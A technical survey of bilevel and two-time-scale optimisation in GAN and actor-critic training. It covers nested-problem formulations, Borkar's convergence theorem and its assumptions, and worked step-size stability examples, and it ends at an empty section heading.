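# Bilevel and Two-Time-Scale Optimisation in Adversarial and Actor-Critic Training

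## Training one model against the optimum of another

Bilevel optimisation minimises one loss while requiring a second loss to be at its own minimum. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does, and training lowers it. In machine learning the two losses usually belong to two models. The outer model is the one that ultimately matters, and it is judged by how well it does once the inner model has adapted to it as well as it can. Solving the inner problem from scratch after every small change to the outer model takes too much computation, so practitioners mostly update both models at once and let the inner one learn faster. This shortcut is called two-time-scale optimisation.

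Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and actor-critic methods both train one model against the optimum of another. In a GAN, a generator produces artificial images or other data, and a discriminator estimates whether a given item is real. In reinforcement learning, an actor-critic method trains a policy for choosing actions (the actor) using a learned estimate of how good those actions are (the critic). Training the generator requires an accurate discriminator, and training the actor requires an accurate critic, but every change to the generator or actor also changes what the discriminator or critic must estimate.

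The nested problem is much older than adversarial or actor-critic training. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced it in the 1930s for games in which a leader moves first and a follower replies, and Zucchet and Sacramento (2022) describe in *Beyond backpropagation* how it came into machine learning. A common example is choosing a penalty on large network weights. The inner problem is to train the network under a given penalty, and the outer problem is to pick the penalty whose trained network makes the fewest errors on data kept out of training.

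### The nested problem

Let $x$ stand for the parameters of the outer model and $y$ for those of the inner model. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, wrote GANs and actor-critic methods in one common form:

$$\min_x F\big(x,\,y^*(x)\big), \qquad y^*(x)=\arg\min_y f(x,y).$$

$F$ is the outer loss and $f$ is the inner loss. The best response $y^*(x)$ is the inner model's optimum when the outer model is fixed at $x$. Substituting the best response into the outer loss gives the outer function, $\Phi(x)=F(x,y^*(x))$, which depends on $x$ alone. Training would be an ordinary minimisation problem if $\Phi$ could be evaluated directly, but computing even one exact value of $\Phi$ requires solving the inner problem completely.

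When $f=-F$, the inner model maximises the function that the outer model minimises, so the nested problem is a min-max problem with $\Phi(x)=\max_y F(x,y)$. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) uses the example $F(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$. If $y$ is fixed at 0, the loss is $-x^2$, which decreases as $x$ moves away from 0. If $y$ is instead the best response, $y^*(x)=5x/2$, the loss is $\Phi(x)=5.25\,x^2$, which has its minimum at 0. A learner that treats its opponent as fixed can therefore move $x$ in the opposite direction from one that accounts for the opponent's response. When $f=F$, both models minimise the same function, so the nesting is unnecessary and one can minimise over $x$ and $y$ together.

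The best response need not be unique. In this report's notation, Zucchet and Sacramento's example is $f(x,y)=y^4-xy^2$. For negative $x$ there is one minimum, at $y=0$. For positive $x$ there are two, at $y=\pm\sqrt{x/2}$, so at $x=0.5$ the inner model may end up at $0.5$ or at $-0.5$. If the outer loss is $F=y$, then $\Phi(0.5)$ could be either value. Much of the theory avoids this by assuming that the inner problem has exactly one solution.

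There are two broad ways to attack the problem by gradient steps. (The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest; training steps the other way.) Hong, Wai and colleagues (2020), in *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization*, contrast them. A double-loop method solves the inner problem to high accuracy, takes one outer step, and starts the inner loop again. A single-loop method takes one noisy step of each kind per round:

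$$y_{k+1}=y_k-\beta_k\,h^{\text{in}}_k,\qquad x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha_k\,h^{\text{out}}_k .$$

The vector $h^{\text{in}}_k$ is a noisy estimate of the inner gradient at $(x_k,y_k)$. The vector $h^{\text{out}}_k$ estimates the hypergradient, which is the gradient of $\Phi$ at $x_k$, using the current $y_{k+1}$ in place of the unknown $y^*(x_k)$. The hypergradient includes a term for how the best response changes with $x$, but this term vanishes in smooth min-max problems without constraints on $y$. Hong and colleagues choose step sizes with $\alpha_k/\beta_k\to 0$, so the outer model moves more and more slowly relative to the inner one. This is meant to keep $y_k$ close to $y^*(x_k)$ without solving for it, and a theorem by Vivek Borkar gives conditions under which this works.

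### First example: the GAN loss

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the generator $G$ and the discriminator $D$ against each other through one quantity:

$$\min_G\max_D V(G,D)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(w)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The generator turns random noise $z$ into a sample, and $D(w)$ is the discriminator's probability that item $w$ came from the real data. This is one of the few nested problems whose best response has a closed form. If $p_g$ is the distribution of generated samples, the best discriminator is

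$$D^*(w)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(w)}{p_{\text{data}}(w)+p_g(w)}.$$

For an image with density 0.3 under the real data and 0.1 under the generator, the optimal discriminator $D^*$ outputs 0.75. Substituting $D^*$ into $V$ gives the outer function, $\Phi(G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero only when they coincide. So $\Phi$ reaches its minimum, $-\log 4\approx-1.386$, exactly when the generator reproduces the data distribution.

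All of this holds only at the best discriminator. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (May 2026), a primer, attaches the same condition to the result. Because $\Phi$ is a maximum over discriminators, any other discriminator gives a value of $V$ below $\Phi$, and the generator is then minimising a lower bound on $\Phi$. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) concludes that such training guarantees nothing about the true divergence. In the extreme case, a discriminator that always outputs ½ gives $V=-\log 4$ for every generator, so even the worst generator has the same loss as a perfect one and receives zero gradient.

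Goodfellow and colleagues did not run the discriminator to its optimum each time, because that would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would overfit. They alternated $k$ discriminator steps with one generator step, using $k = 1$ in their experiments, and expected the discriminator to stay near its optimum "so long as G changes slowly enough". Their convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that the updates adjust the distribution $p_g$ directly, in which the problem is convex. It therefore does not cover the alternating steps or the use of neural networks. They acknowledged that parameterising the generator as a network introduces multiple critical points, and justified the choice by the good performance of neural networks in practice.

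Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated samples with high confidence, and $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ becomes nearly flat. "Generative Adversarial Nets" therefore proposes training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which keeps the same fixed point but gives a much stronger gradient early on. The two losses are then no longer exact opposites, so a GAN trained this way is a nested problem but not a min-max problem.

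### Second example: actor and critic

In reinforcement learning an agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. A policy $\pi_\theta(a\,|\,s)$, with parameters $\theta$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a high return: the sum of all rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ (say 0.9) that shrinks each reward for every step of delay. The value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return after taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

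$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action. The value of now is the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. If every step pays 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the value is 10, because $10=1+0.9\times10$.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns this equation into an update rule. Suppose the current estimate is 8. The right-hand side is then $1+0.9\times8=8.2$, and the learner moves its estimate part of the way from 8 to 8.2. Repeated updates move the estimate towards 10. The target depends on the estimate, but TD learning treats it as a constant when taking the gradient. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) calls this a semi-gradient. The exact gradient of the squared Bellman error would need two independent draws of the next state from the same starting point, which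 ordinary experience does not supply. Because it uses a semi-gradient, TD learning is not in general plain descent on a loss, so "$y^*(x)$ minimises $f$" describes a TD critic only loosely.

The actor improves by the policy gradient. Its formula comes from Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*; up to a constant factor it is

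$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\,|\,s)\;Q^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return and the average runs over the states and actions that the policy itself produces, with later ones discounted. In words: shift probability towards the actions with higher value. Nobody knows the true $Q^\pi$, so an actor-critic method puts a learned critic $Q_w$, with parameters $w$, in its place. With "compatible" features, which tie the critic's form to the policy's, the replacement leaves the gradient exact once the critic has reached its optimum. An arbitrary neural critic carries no such promise.

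Pfau and Vinyals explain that how much a bad critic harms training depends on how the method uses it. Some methods use the critic only as a baseline, a number subtracted from observed returns to reduce noise, so even a poor estimate leaves the policy gradient correct on average. Others optimise the policy directly against the critic's values. In these methods an error can reinforce itself, because the policy settles on actions that the critic overrates and never visits the states that would provide the data to correct it.

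### A GAN as an actor-critic method

In both GANs and actor-critic methods, one model produces something and a second model evaluates it, and only the second has direct access to the real data or the real reward. Pfau and Vinyals made this similarity exact by building an environment in which actor-critic learning becomes GAN training. Each action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then shows either the actor's image or a real one, with equal probability, and gives a reward of 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. The environment is stateless because nothing carries over to the next round.

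Actor-critic training needs a few adjustments to match a GAN. The actor must not see the current state, or it could copy the real image. The critic's loss is the GAN's cross-entropy rather than the usual squared Bellman error, and the gradients passed back to the actor need a matching scale factor. The actor skips its update when the environment shows a real image.

Unusually, the actor in this environment has no influence on the reward, which depends on the coin alone. The true policy gradient is therefore always zero, and the true value of every policy is ½. The critic cannot infer this from examples, so it learns which visible features go with a reward, and the actor moves towards those features. This brings no extra reward, and the critic lowers its estimate for those features. On this account, GAN training is adversarial because the critic keeps learning a correlation that the actor's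 updates then remove. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the actor's choices do change the reward, and the two losses are complementary rather than opposed.

Pfau and Vinyals compared GANs with actor-critic methods so that each field could borrow the other's stabilising techniques, but some did not transfer. Replay buffers, which store past samples, work well for critics, but when Pfau and Vinyals tried them on GANs, they could not obtain correct samples even for simple distributions. They also noted that earlier work on nested problems had largely treated cases in which both levels are "linear or convex programs", while the new applications used deep networks at both. This gap between theory and practice has since narrowed in places but has not closed.

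### Which model is the outer one

In their equations, Pfau and Vinyals put the discriminator or critic in the outer problem, where the loss is the discriminator's classification error or the critic's Bellman error. The generator or actor is the inner model, solved again for each setting of the discriminator or critic. Most later work reverses this order. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) puts the generator's minimisation in the outer loop, Jin and colleagues describe a GAN as a game in which the first player picks a generator, and *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (2019) favours the same sequential interpretation.

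The order of minimisation and maximisation matters in general, though not when the loss is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$ and the usual side conditions hold. Take $F(x,y)=\sin(x+y)$, with $x$ minimising and $y$ maximising. The outcome is always 1 if $y$ is optimised after $x$ is fixed, and always $-1$ if $x$ is optimised after $y$ is fixed. For GANs, the wrong order leads to collapse, because the best generator against a fixed discriminator maps all noise to whichever image has the highest score. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this collapse when the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator.

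*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) presents both versions side by side for actor-critic learning and gives an example that can be solved by hand. The example has one step, the action is a number $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the reward is $-\theta^2/5$, so the best action is 0. The critic is $Q_w(\theta)=w\theta$. The actor chooses $\theta$ to maximise $w\theta$, and the critic chooses $w$ to minimise the squared gap between $w\theta$ and the true reward.

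If the actor is the outer problem, the critic's best response is $w^*(\theta)=-\theta/5$, so the actor's objective becomes the true reward, $-\theta^2/5$, and the actor finds $\theta=0$. If the critic is the outer problem, the actor's best response is $\theta=1$ for any positive $w$ and $\theta=-1$ for any negative $w$, which are the two worst actions available. The critic's error is then $(|w|+1/5)^2$, which falls as $w$ approaches 0 while the actor stays at one of these two actions. At $w=0$ every action is a best response, so the problem no longer determines what the actor does.

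Zheng and colleagues also compared the two orders on simulated control tasks with neural networks, and the version with the actor outside always did better. They attribute this to the critic's squared-error loss, which makes the critic's problem easier to solve well and so better suited to the inner level. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The reverse order is also defensible. Wen and colleagues show that solving the critic fully before each actor step gives the policy gradient or classical policy iteration, while solving the policy fully against the current critic gives Q-learning, one of the most successful methods in the field.

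*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) again puts the critic at the outer level. The critic and actor are both language models. The critic comments on a first attempt at a problem, and the actor learns to use the comments. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy was 36.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 39.6% with comments from a fixed critic and 46.6% with both models trained. But both levels have the same objective ($f=F$), the expected reward of the revised answer, so the nesting order doesn't matter. The gain is therefore evidence for training the critic on the actor's success, but not for any particular nesting order.

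Another line of work treats the entire reinforcement-learning problem as the inner problem. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the outer variable shapes the reward, and the actor and critic together solve the inner problem. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) uses a similar setup with a neural policy and a non-linear critic.

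### Curvature, and what "converges" means

Theorems about nested problems depend on the shape of the losses. A stationary point, where the gradient is zero, need not be a minimum. For example, $(y^2-1)^2$ has minima of 0 at $y=\pm1$, but it also has a stationary point at $y=0$, where its value is 1 and any small move lowers it.

A loss is smooth with constant $L$ if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. For $y^2$ the gradient is $2y$, so $L=2$. Smoothness limits how sharply a loss can curve, which determines how large a step is safe.

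A loss is strongly convex with constant $\mu>0$ if it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|y\|^2$, and it then has exactly one minimum. For example, $y^2$ is strongly convex with $\mu=2$, but $y^4$ is not, because its curvature is zero at 0. In the example of Zheng and colleagues, the condition fails at the best action, because the critic's loss has curvature $2\theta^2$ in $w$, which goes to zero as the actor approaches that action.

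The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition asks for less. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, state it as

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla g(y)\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\big(g(y)-g_{\min}\big)\quad\text{for all } y.$$

The condition allows a small gradient only where the loss is nearly optimal, so every stationary point is a global minimum. There may be many such points. For example, $(y_1+y_2-1)^2$ satisfies the condition with $\mu=4$ and has a line of minima. The loss also need not be convex. Karimi and colleagues give the example $y^2+3\sin^2 y$, which satisfies the condition with $\mu=1/32$. They also prove that each step of gradient descent with step size $1/L$ multiplies the gap to the optimum by at most $1-\mu/L$. In their example $L=8$, so this factor is $1-1/256$, and a thousand steps reduce the gap to at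 most about 2% of its starting value.

In a nested problem, the condition number $\kappa=L/\mu$ also limits how far the best response can move per unit change in the outer variable. For $f(x,y)=0.005\,y^2-xy$, the curvature in $y$ is $\mu=0.01$ and $L$ is about 1, so $\kappa$ is about 100. The best response is $y^*(x)=100x$, so moving the outer model by one unit moves the inner model's optimum by 100 units.

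Researchers use "converges" for results of widely different strength. Sometimes it means that the parameters settle, which Zheng and colleagues prove for their method when training starts close enough to a stable equilibrium. Often it means only that the gradient of $\Phi$ becomes small, and the parameters may still not settle. For example, the gradient of $e^{-x}$ approaches zero as $x$ grows without bound. The most useful results bound the distance from the best achievable performance. Hong and colleagues prove such a bound for a natural actor-critic method (one that rescales the policy gradient to suit the geometry of policies) with a linear critic, where the expected reward approaches that of a globally optimal policy.

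When the outer function is strongly convex, a small gradient implies a small gap to the optimal value and a small distance from the optimum, so it hardly matters which of the three a convergence proof bounds. The choice matters for neural networks because, as Karimi and colleagues note, typical deep feed-forward networks have stationary points that are not optimal. Even if a proof shows that a generator's gradient goes to zero, the generator may still produce poor images.

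## How two learning speeds stand in for solving the inner problem

A double-loop method gets slower as it gets more accurate, because the wait between outer steps has to keep growing for the error in the inner solution to vanish (Konda and Tsitsiklis, *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation*, 2004). Two-time-scale stochastic approximation removes this wait by updating both models at every step. The convergence proof goes back to Borkar's *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (1997), which compares the noisy updates with a pair of differential equations.

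A game with one number on each side is enough to follow the argument. Let

$$F(x,y)=-\tfrac12x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2,$$

where the outer player chooses $x$ to make $F$ small and the inner player chooses $y$ to make it large. For fixed $x$ the slope in $y$ is $2x-y$, so the best response is $y^*(x)=2x$. Substituting it gives $\Phi(x)=1.5\,x^2$, which has its minimum at 0, and a double-loop method would walk $x$ down to 0. A player who takes gradient steps on $F$ with $y$ wherever it happens to be moves $x$ in the direction $x-2y$ instead. From $x=1$, $y=0$ that direction leads away from 0. It turns round only when $y$ exceeds $x/2$, a quarter of its best-response value, so the outcome depends on how quickly $y$ gets there.

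### The coupled updates

Write $v^{\text{in}}$ and $v^{\text{out}}$ for the average directions in which the two models move, and $N$ and $M$ for the noise around those averages:

$$y_{k+1}=y_k+\beta_k\big[v^{\text{in}}(x_k,y_k)+N_{k+1}\big],\qquad x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha_k\big[v^{\text{out}}(x_k,y_k)+M_{k+1}\big].$$

In the game, $v^{\text{in}}=2x-y$ and $v^{\text{out}}=x-2y$. The update directions need not be gradients of any loss, so the theorem can also apply to a TD critic. In that case, $y^*(x)$ is the point to which the inner update converges when $x$ is held fixed.

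The step sizes must satisfy

$$\sum_k\alpha_k=\sum_k\beta_k=\infty,\qquad \sum_k\big(\alpha_k^2+\beta_k^2\big)<\infty,\qquad \frac{\alpha_k}{\beta_k}\to0 .$$

For example, $\alpha_k=1/k$ and $\beta_k=k^{-2/3}$ meet all these conditions. The time-scale ratio $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ is then $k^{1/3}$, which is 10 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 1,000,000.

The noise must average to zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance may grow no faster than the squared size of the parameters. A constant bias would move the end point. If the inner gradient in the game is always 0.3 too high, $y$ settles at $2x+0.3$ and $x$ ends at $-0.2$. In reinforcement learning, the errors are also correlated, because each state depends on the one before. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, handles this by letting the updates depend on a Markov chain (a random process whose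 next state depends only on the current one) and averaging the update directions over the chain's long-run distribution.

### From noisy steps to differential equations

Borkar (2008), in the textbook *Stochastic Approximation*, treats each step size as a length of time. An update $y\leftarrow y+\beta v$ is then one step of Euler's method for the differential equation $\dot y=v$, where $\dot y$ is the rate of change of $y$. The method follows the current direction $v$ for a time $\beta$, then recomputes the direction. Its error shrinks to zero as the step size does.

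The finite sum of squared steps limits how much noise accumulates. Suppose each noise term has variance 1 and the steps are $1/k$. All the noise added after step 1,000 then has a combined standard deviation of about 0.03. With a constant step of 0.1, a single update adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times as much. The infinite sum of steps ensures that the model can travel far enough to reach the solution. Steps of $1/k^2$ add up to only about 1.64, so a model moving at speed 1 or less could never reach a solution further than that from its starting point.

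In his lecture slides *Algorithms on Networks* (2024), Borkar makes the comparison precise. He joins the successive parameter values into a continuous path and compares it, over a fixed length of time, with the solution of the differential equation that starts from a point on that path. The largest gap between the two tends to zero as the starting point moves later into training. The bound comes from Gronwall's inequality, which limits how fast two nearby solutions of a differential equation can separate.

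With two step sizes there are two clocks. Under the schedules above, a million updates advance the inner clock by about 300 units and the outer clock by about 14. Measured on the inner clock, the pair behaves like

$$\dot y=v^{\text{in}}(x,y),\qquad \dot x=\varepsilon\,v^{\text{out}}(x,y),$$

with $\varepsilon=\alpha_k/\beta_k$ shrinking to zero. This is a singularly perturbed differential equation, a type that engineers had studied long before in control theory. In the limit $x$ stands still and $y$ runs to $y^*(x)$. In the game, with $x$ frozen, the gap $y-2x$ shrinks like $e^{-t}$.

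Because $x$ is still changing, the proof has to show that $y$ keeps up with a moving target. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, summarise Borkar's approach, which treats the outer model's motion as a disturbance of the inner equation. Because the ratio of step sizes tends to zero, the disturbance eventually becomes too small to stop the inner variable from converging.

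That leaves the outer model. During one unit of outer time the inner clock advances by many units, and by more and more as training goes on, so $y$ is close to $y^*(x)$ practically all the time. Putting the best response in place of $y$ gives an equation in $x$ alone:

$$\dot x=v^{\text{out}}\big(x,\,y^*(x)\big).$$

In the game, the right-hand side is $x-2(2x)=-3x$, so the equation is gradient descent on $\Phi=1.5\,x^2$. If solutions of the equation converge to the same point $x^*$ from every starting point, and the assumptions below hold, then $(x_k,y_k)$ converges to $(x^*,y^*(x^*))$ with probability 1.

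Borkar calls the outer variable "quasi-static" and the inner one "quasi-equilibrated". Borkar and Pattathil (2018), in *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation*, describe the scheme as an incremental imitation of nested loops, which suits reinforcement learning because the data arrive one step at a time. *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives an example in which a random process yields rewards, a parameter controls its transition probabilities, and the aim is to maximise the long-run average reward. The outer update adjusts the parameter, and the inner update replaces the loop that would otherwise run for each parameter value.

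When both directions are linear, the argument comes down to two stability checks. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, writes the equations as

$$\dot x=A_{11}x+A_{12}y,\qquad \varepsilon\,\dot y=A_{21}x+A_{22}y,$$

and requires that all eigenvalues of $A_{22}$ and of $A_{11}-A_{12}A_{22}^{-1}A_{21}$ have negative real parts. The first matrix governs the inner variable with $x$ frozen. The second governs the outer variable with the best response substituted. In the game they are the single numbers $-1$ and $-3$. Neither check applies to $A_{11}$ by itself, and in the game $A_{11}=+1$, so $x$ runs away from 0 whenever $y$ stays at 0. A fast inner player is what makes the game converge. Vidyasagar names actor-critic methods as a case of the same kind, where the joint equation is unstable at equal speeds but becomes stable when the inner variable is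 fast enough.

### What the theorem assumes

Besides the conditions on steps and noise, the proof rests on four assumptions about the equations and the parameters.

Both directions must be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the parameters changes the direction by at most a fixed multiple of that change. For gradient updates, this is the smoothness condition met earlier. It guarantees that the differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting point and that the solution depends continuously on that point. Without it, the updates can behave very differently from the equation's solutions. For example, every solution of $\dot y=-y^3$ goes to 0, but updates with a step size of 0.1 go from $y=5$ to $-7.5$, then to about 35, and then grow without bound. Heusel and colleagues note that the assumption excludes networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. Even with smooth units,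 the gradient of a multi-layer network contains products of weights from different layers, which can grow faster than linearly, so in general one can expect a Lipschitz bound only within a bounded region.

For every $x$, the inner equation must have a single resting point $y^*(x)$ that attracts all starting points, and $y^*(x)$ must be a Lipschitz function of $x$. If there are several resting points, the outer equation is no longer well defined, because it doesn't specify which one to substitute. Borkar's 2024 paper shows that the outer variable then follows a differential inclusion, which fixes only a set of allowed velocities at each moment. This set contains every average velocity that the inner equation could produce in the long run.

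This conclusion is much weaker. Suppose the inner loss is $(y^2-1)^2$, with minima at $\pm1$, and the outer direction is $y-x$, so that $x$ follows $y$. In practice $x$ should end near 1 or near $-1$. But the inner equation can also rest at 0, and the inclusion allows any mixture of the three resting points, so it shows only that $x$ ends up between $-1$ and $1$. Borkar considers using the existing theory of small random disturbances to pick out the stable resting points, but concludes that it does not carry over directly, because the noise here acts on the same time scale as the update itself. He gives stochastic gradient descent on a non-convex function as perhaps the simplest case with several resting points, and this is the usual case for a neural network.

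Even when the best response is unique, the inner variable may fail to track it if it jumps. Let the inner direction be $y^*(x)-y$, with $y^*(x)=1$ for positive $x$ and $-1$ for negative $x$, and let the outer direction be $-y$. When $x$ is positive, $y$ rises and pushes $x$ down, and when $x$ is negative the reverse happens. Both variables end at 0, where $y$ is one unit away from either best response. Making the inner player faster does not help, because the best response can move by two units while $x$ hardly moves.

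The third assumption is that the outer equation has a single point that attracts all starting points. Changing one coefficient of the game is enough to violate it. With $F=-\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12xy-\tfrac12y^2$, the best response is $y^*(x)=x/2$ and the outer function is $\Phi(x)=-0.375\,x^2$. The outer equation is then $\dot x=0.75\,x$, and $x$ grows without limit at every time-scale ratio. The inner player responds optimally and the outer player correctly descends $\Phi$, but $\Phi$ has no minimum. A weaker result can still hold when there are several attracting points. According to Borkar's slides, updates in the single-speed case converge to one of the stable resting points if these points are isolated, if no other long-run behaviour (such as a cycle) is possible, and if the noise pushes in every direction. Which point training reaches depends on the starting point and chance.

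The last assumption, that the parameters stay bounded throughout training, is awkward because it concerns the algorithm's output and cannot be read directly off the equations. The proof needs it because it compares the algorithm with a differential equation, and the error terms in that comparison depend on the size of the parameters. The noise may also grow with the parameters. If the parameters grow without bound, the errors may not vanish. Borkar remarks that boundedness "usually needs to be established separately". Sharrock (2022) still assumes it in *Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation for Bilevel Optimisation Problems in Continuous-Time Models*, despite requiring a strongly convex inner problem.

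Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar (2017), in *A stability criterion for two timescale stochastic approximation schemes*, gave the first sufficient conditions for boundedness with two time scales, twenty years after Borkar's theorem. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a recent version of such conditions. The method evaluates each direction at parameters $c$ times as large, divides the result by $c$, and lets $c$ grow, so that only the behaviour far from the origin remains. If solutions of the limiting inner equation still settle for each $x$, and solutions of the limiting outer equation then go to 0, large parameters always get pulled back. The game immediately satisfies these conditions because its directions are linear, so rescaling leaves them unchanged.

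Vidyasagar points out that the single-speed form of this test can never succeed if the pull towards the solution grows more slowly than the distance, even when the pull is in the right direction, because the zoomed-out equation is then zero everywhere. His own proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that the differential equation always reduces. He shows that, apart from error terms with a finite sum, this quantity also falls on average under the noisy updates. A classical theorem of Robbins and Siegmund then gives both boundedness and convergence. But he has to assume that the two-speed equation approaches its solution exponentially fast from every starting point. He also says that the method works poorly when the equations have several solutions, so it helps little with the second assumption. Practitioners often avoid the question of boundedness by adding weight decay, a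 penalty that pulls large weights back towards zero.

### The game at a constant ratio

In practice people usually choose two fixed step sizes and hold the ratio $\tau=\beta/\alpha$ constant. With outer time as the clock, the game becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot x\\ \dot y\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\ 2\tau&-\tau\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\ y\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal) is $1-\tau$ and its determinant is $3\tau$. A two-variable linear system converges to 0 from every starting point exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive, which here means $\tau>1$. At $\tau=1$ the two players circle 0 at a constant amplitude. For $0<\tau<1$ they diverge, even though $\Phi$ is bowl-shaped with its minimum at 0.

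The threshold is finite, so the inner player does not have to be infinitely fast. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) proves that a sufficiently regular resting point has such a threshold exactly when it is a strict local minimax point, meaning one that is locally optimal for the outer player after accounting for the inner player's reply. The origin of the game is such a point, but it is not a local Nash point, because the outer player gains by moving away when $y$ is held at 0.

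Real training takes finite steps, which changes the numbers. Suppose the outer step is 0.1, the inner step is $0.1\tau$, and both updates use the same current $x$ and $y$. For $\tau$ between about 0.07 and 13.9, the players oscillate, and each step multiplies the size of the oscillation by $\sqrt{1.1-0.07\tau}$. Outside that range, one has to compute the eigenvalues directly.

| Ratio $\tau$ | Inner step | Error multiplied per step by | Behaviour |
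|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.03 | spirals outwards |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.015 | spirals outwards slowly |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.906 | spirals inwards |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.40 | settles quickly |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.60 | settles, with the inner player overshooting |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.03 | diverges, with the inner player overshooting |

Multiplying the error by 1.03 at each step makes it more than 20 times larger after 100 steps, while multiplying it by 0.906 makes it about 20,000 times smaller. At $\tau=1$, the differential equation's solutions are closed circles, but the finite steps spiral outward. With an outer step of 0.1, the stable range of $\tau$ starts at about 1.43 instead of 1.

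The stable range for the ratio of inner to outer step size ends at about 24.7. With $x$ frozen, each inner update with step size $\beta$ multiplies the inner player's error by $1-\beta$. Once $\beta$ exceeds 2, every update overshoots the best response by more than the previous error. The coupling to $x$ moves this limit to an inner step of about 2.47. Stable ratios above 24.7 require a smaller outer step. With an outer step of 0.01, the stable range runs from about 1.03 to 204, but the outer player then needs roughly ten times as many updates to cover the same distance.

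### Decaying steps and constant steps

Borkar's theorem does not cover these constant-step runs, because their squared steps have an infinite sum and the ratio between the two step sizes does not grow. The infinite sum matters as soon as the gradients are noisy. If independent noise of variance 1 is added to each gradient in the game at $\tau=4$ with an outer step of 0.1, $x$ keeps fluctuating around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.46, however long training lasts. Cutting both steps by a factor of ten reduces the standard deviation to about 0.12. Only steps that shrink towards zero remove the fluctuation altogether.

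A constant ratio also keeps the inner player behind for as long as the outer player moves. At $\tau=20$, after the initial transient, $y$ is about $2.5x$ rather than $2x$, because $x$ is shrinking and $y$ is still adjusting to earlier, larger values of $x$. At $\tau=100$, with a suitably smaller outer step, $y$ is about $2.06x$. The lag does no lasting harm in this game because it vanishes as $x$ comes to rest. More generally, when there is no noise, the two equations have the same resting points at every ratio, and the ratio determines only which of them are stable.

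The theorem uses a ratio that grows without limit because, as Konda and Tsitsiklis explain, the ratio a problem needs depends on functions that the person running the algorithm usually does not know. A growing ratio is the "safe choice" because it eventually passes any finite threshold. If the ratio instead tends to a constant, they treat the scheme as essentially a single-time-scale algorithm, and one has to check the stability of both variables together, as with the matrix above.

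The safe choice can still leave the game unstable early in training. With $\alpha_k=1/k$ and $\beta_k=0.1\,k^{-2/3}$, every condition of the theorem holds, but the ratio $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ stays below 1 until update 1000, and until then the game is on the unstable side of its threshold. The theorem guarantees recovery only in the limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover a run that stops after 500 updates.

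How much faster the inner model learns depends on the scale of its loss as well as the ratio of step sizes, $\tau$. Multiplying the inner player's loss by ten without changing either step size has exactly the same effect as making $\tau$ ten times larger. Heusel and colleagues similarly observe that the two networks in a GAN disturb each other by different amounts, so a generator with the larger learning rate may still disturb the discriminator very little. In their experiments, they therefore looked for pairs of learning rates at which the generator changed slowly enough for the discriminator to converge, rather than deriving a ratio from the theorem.

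## Convergence rates for linear and curved systems

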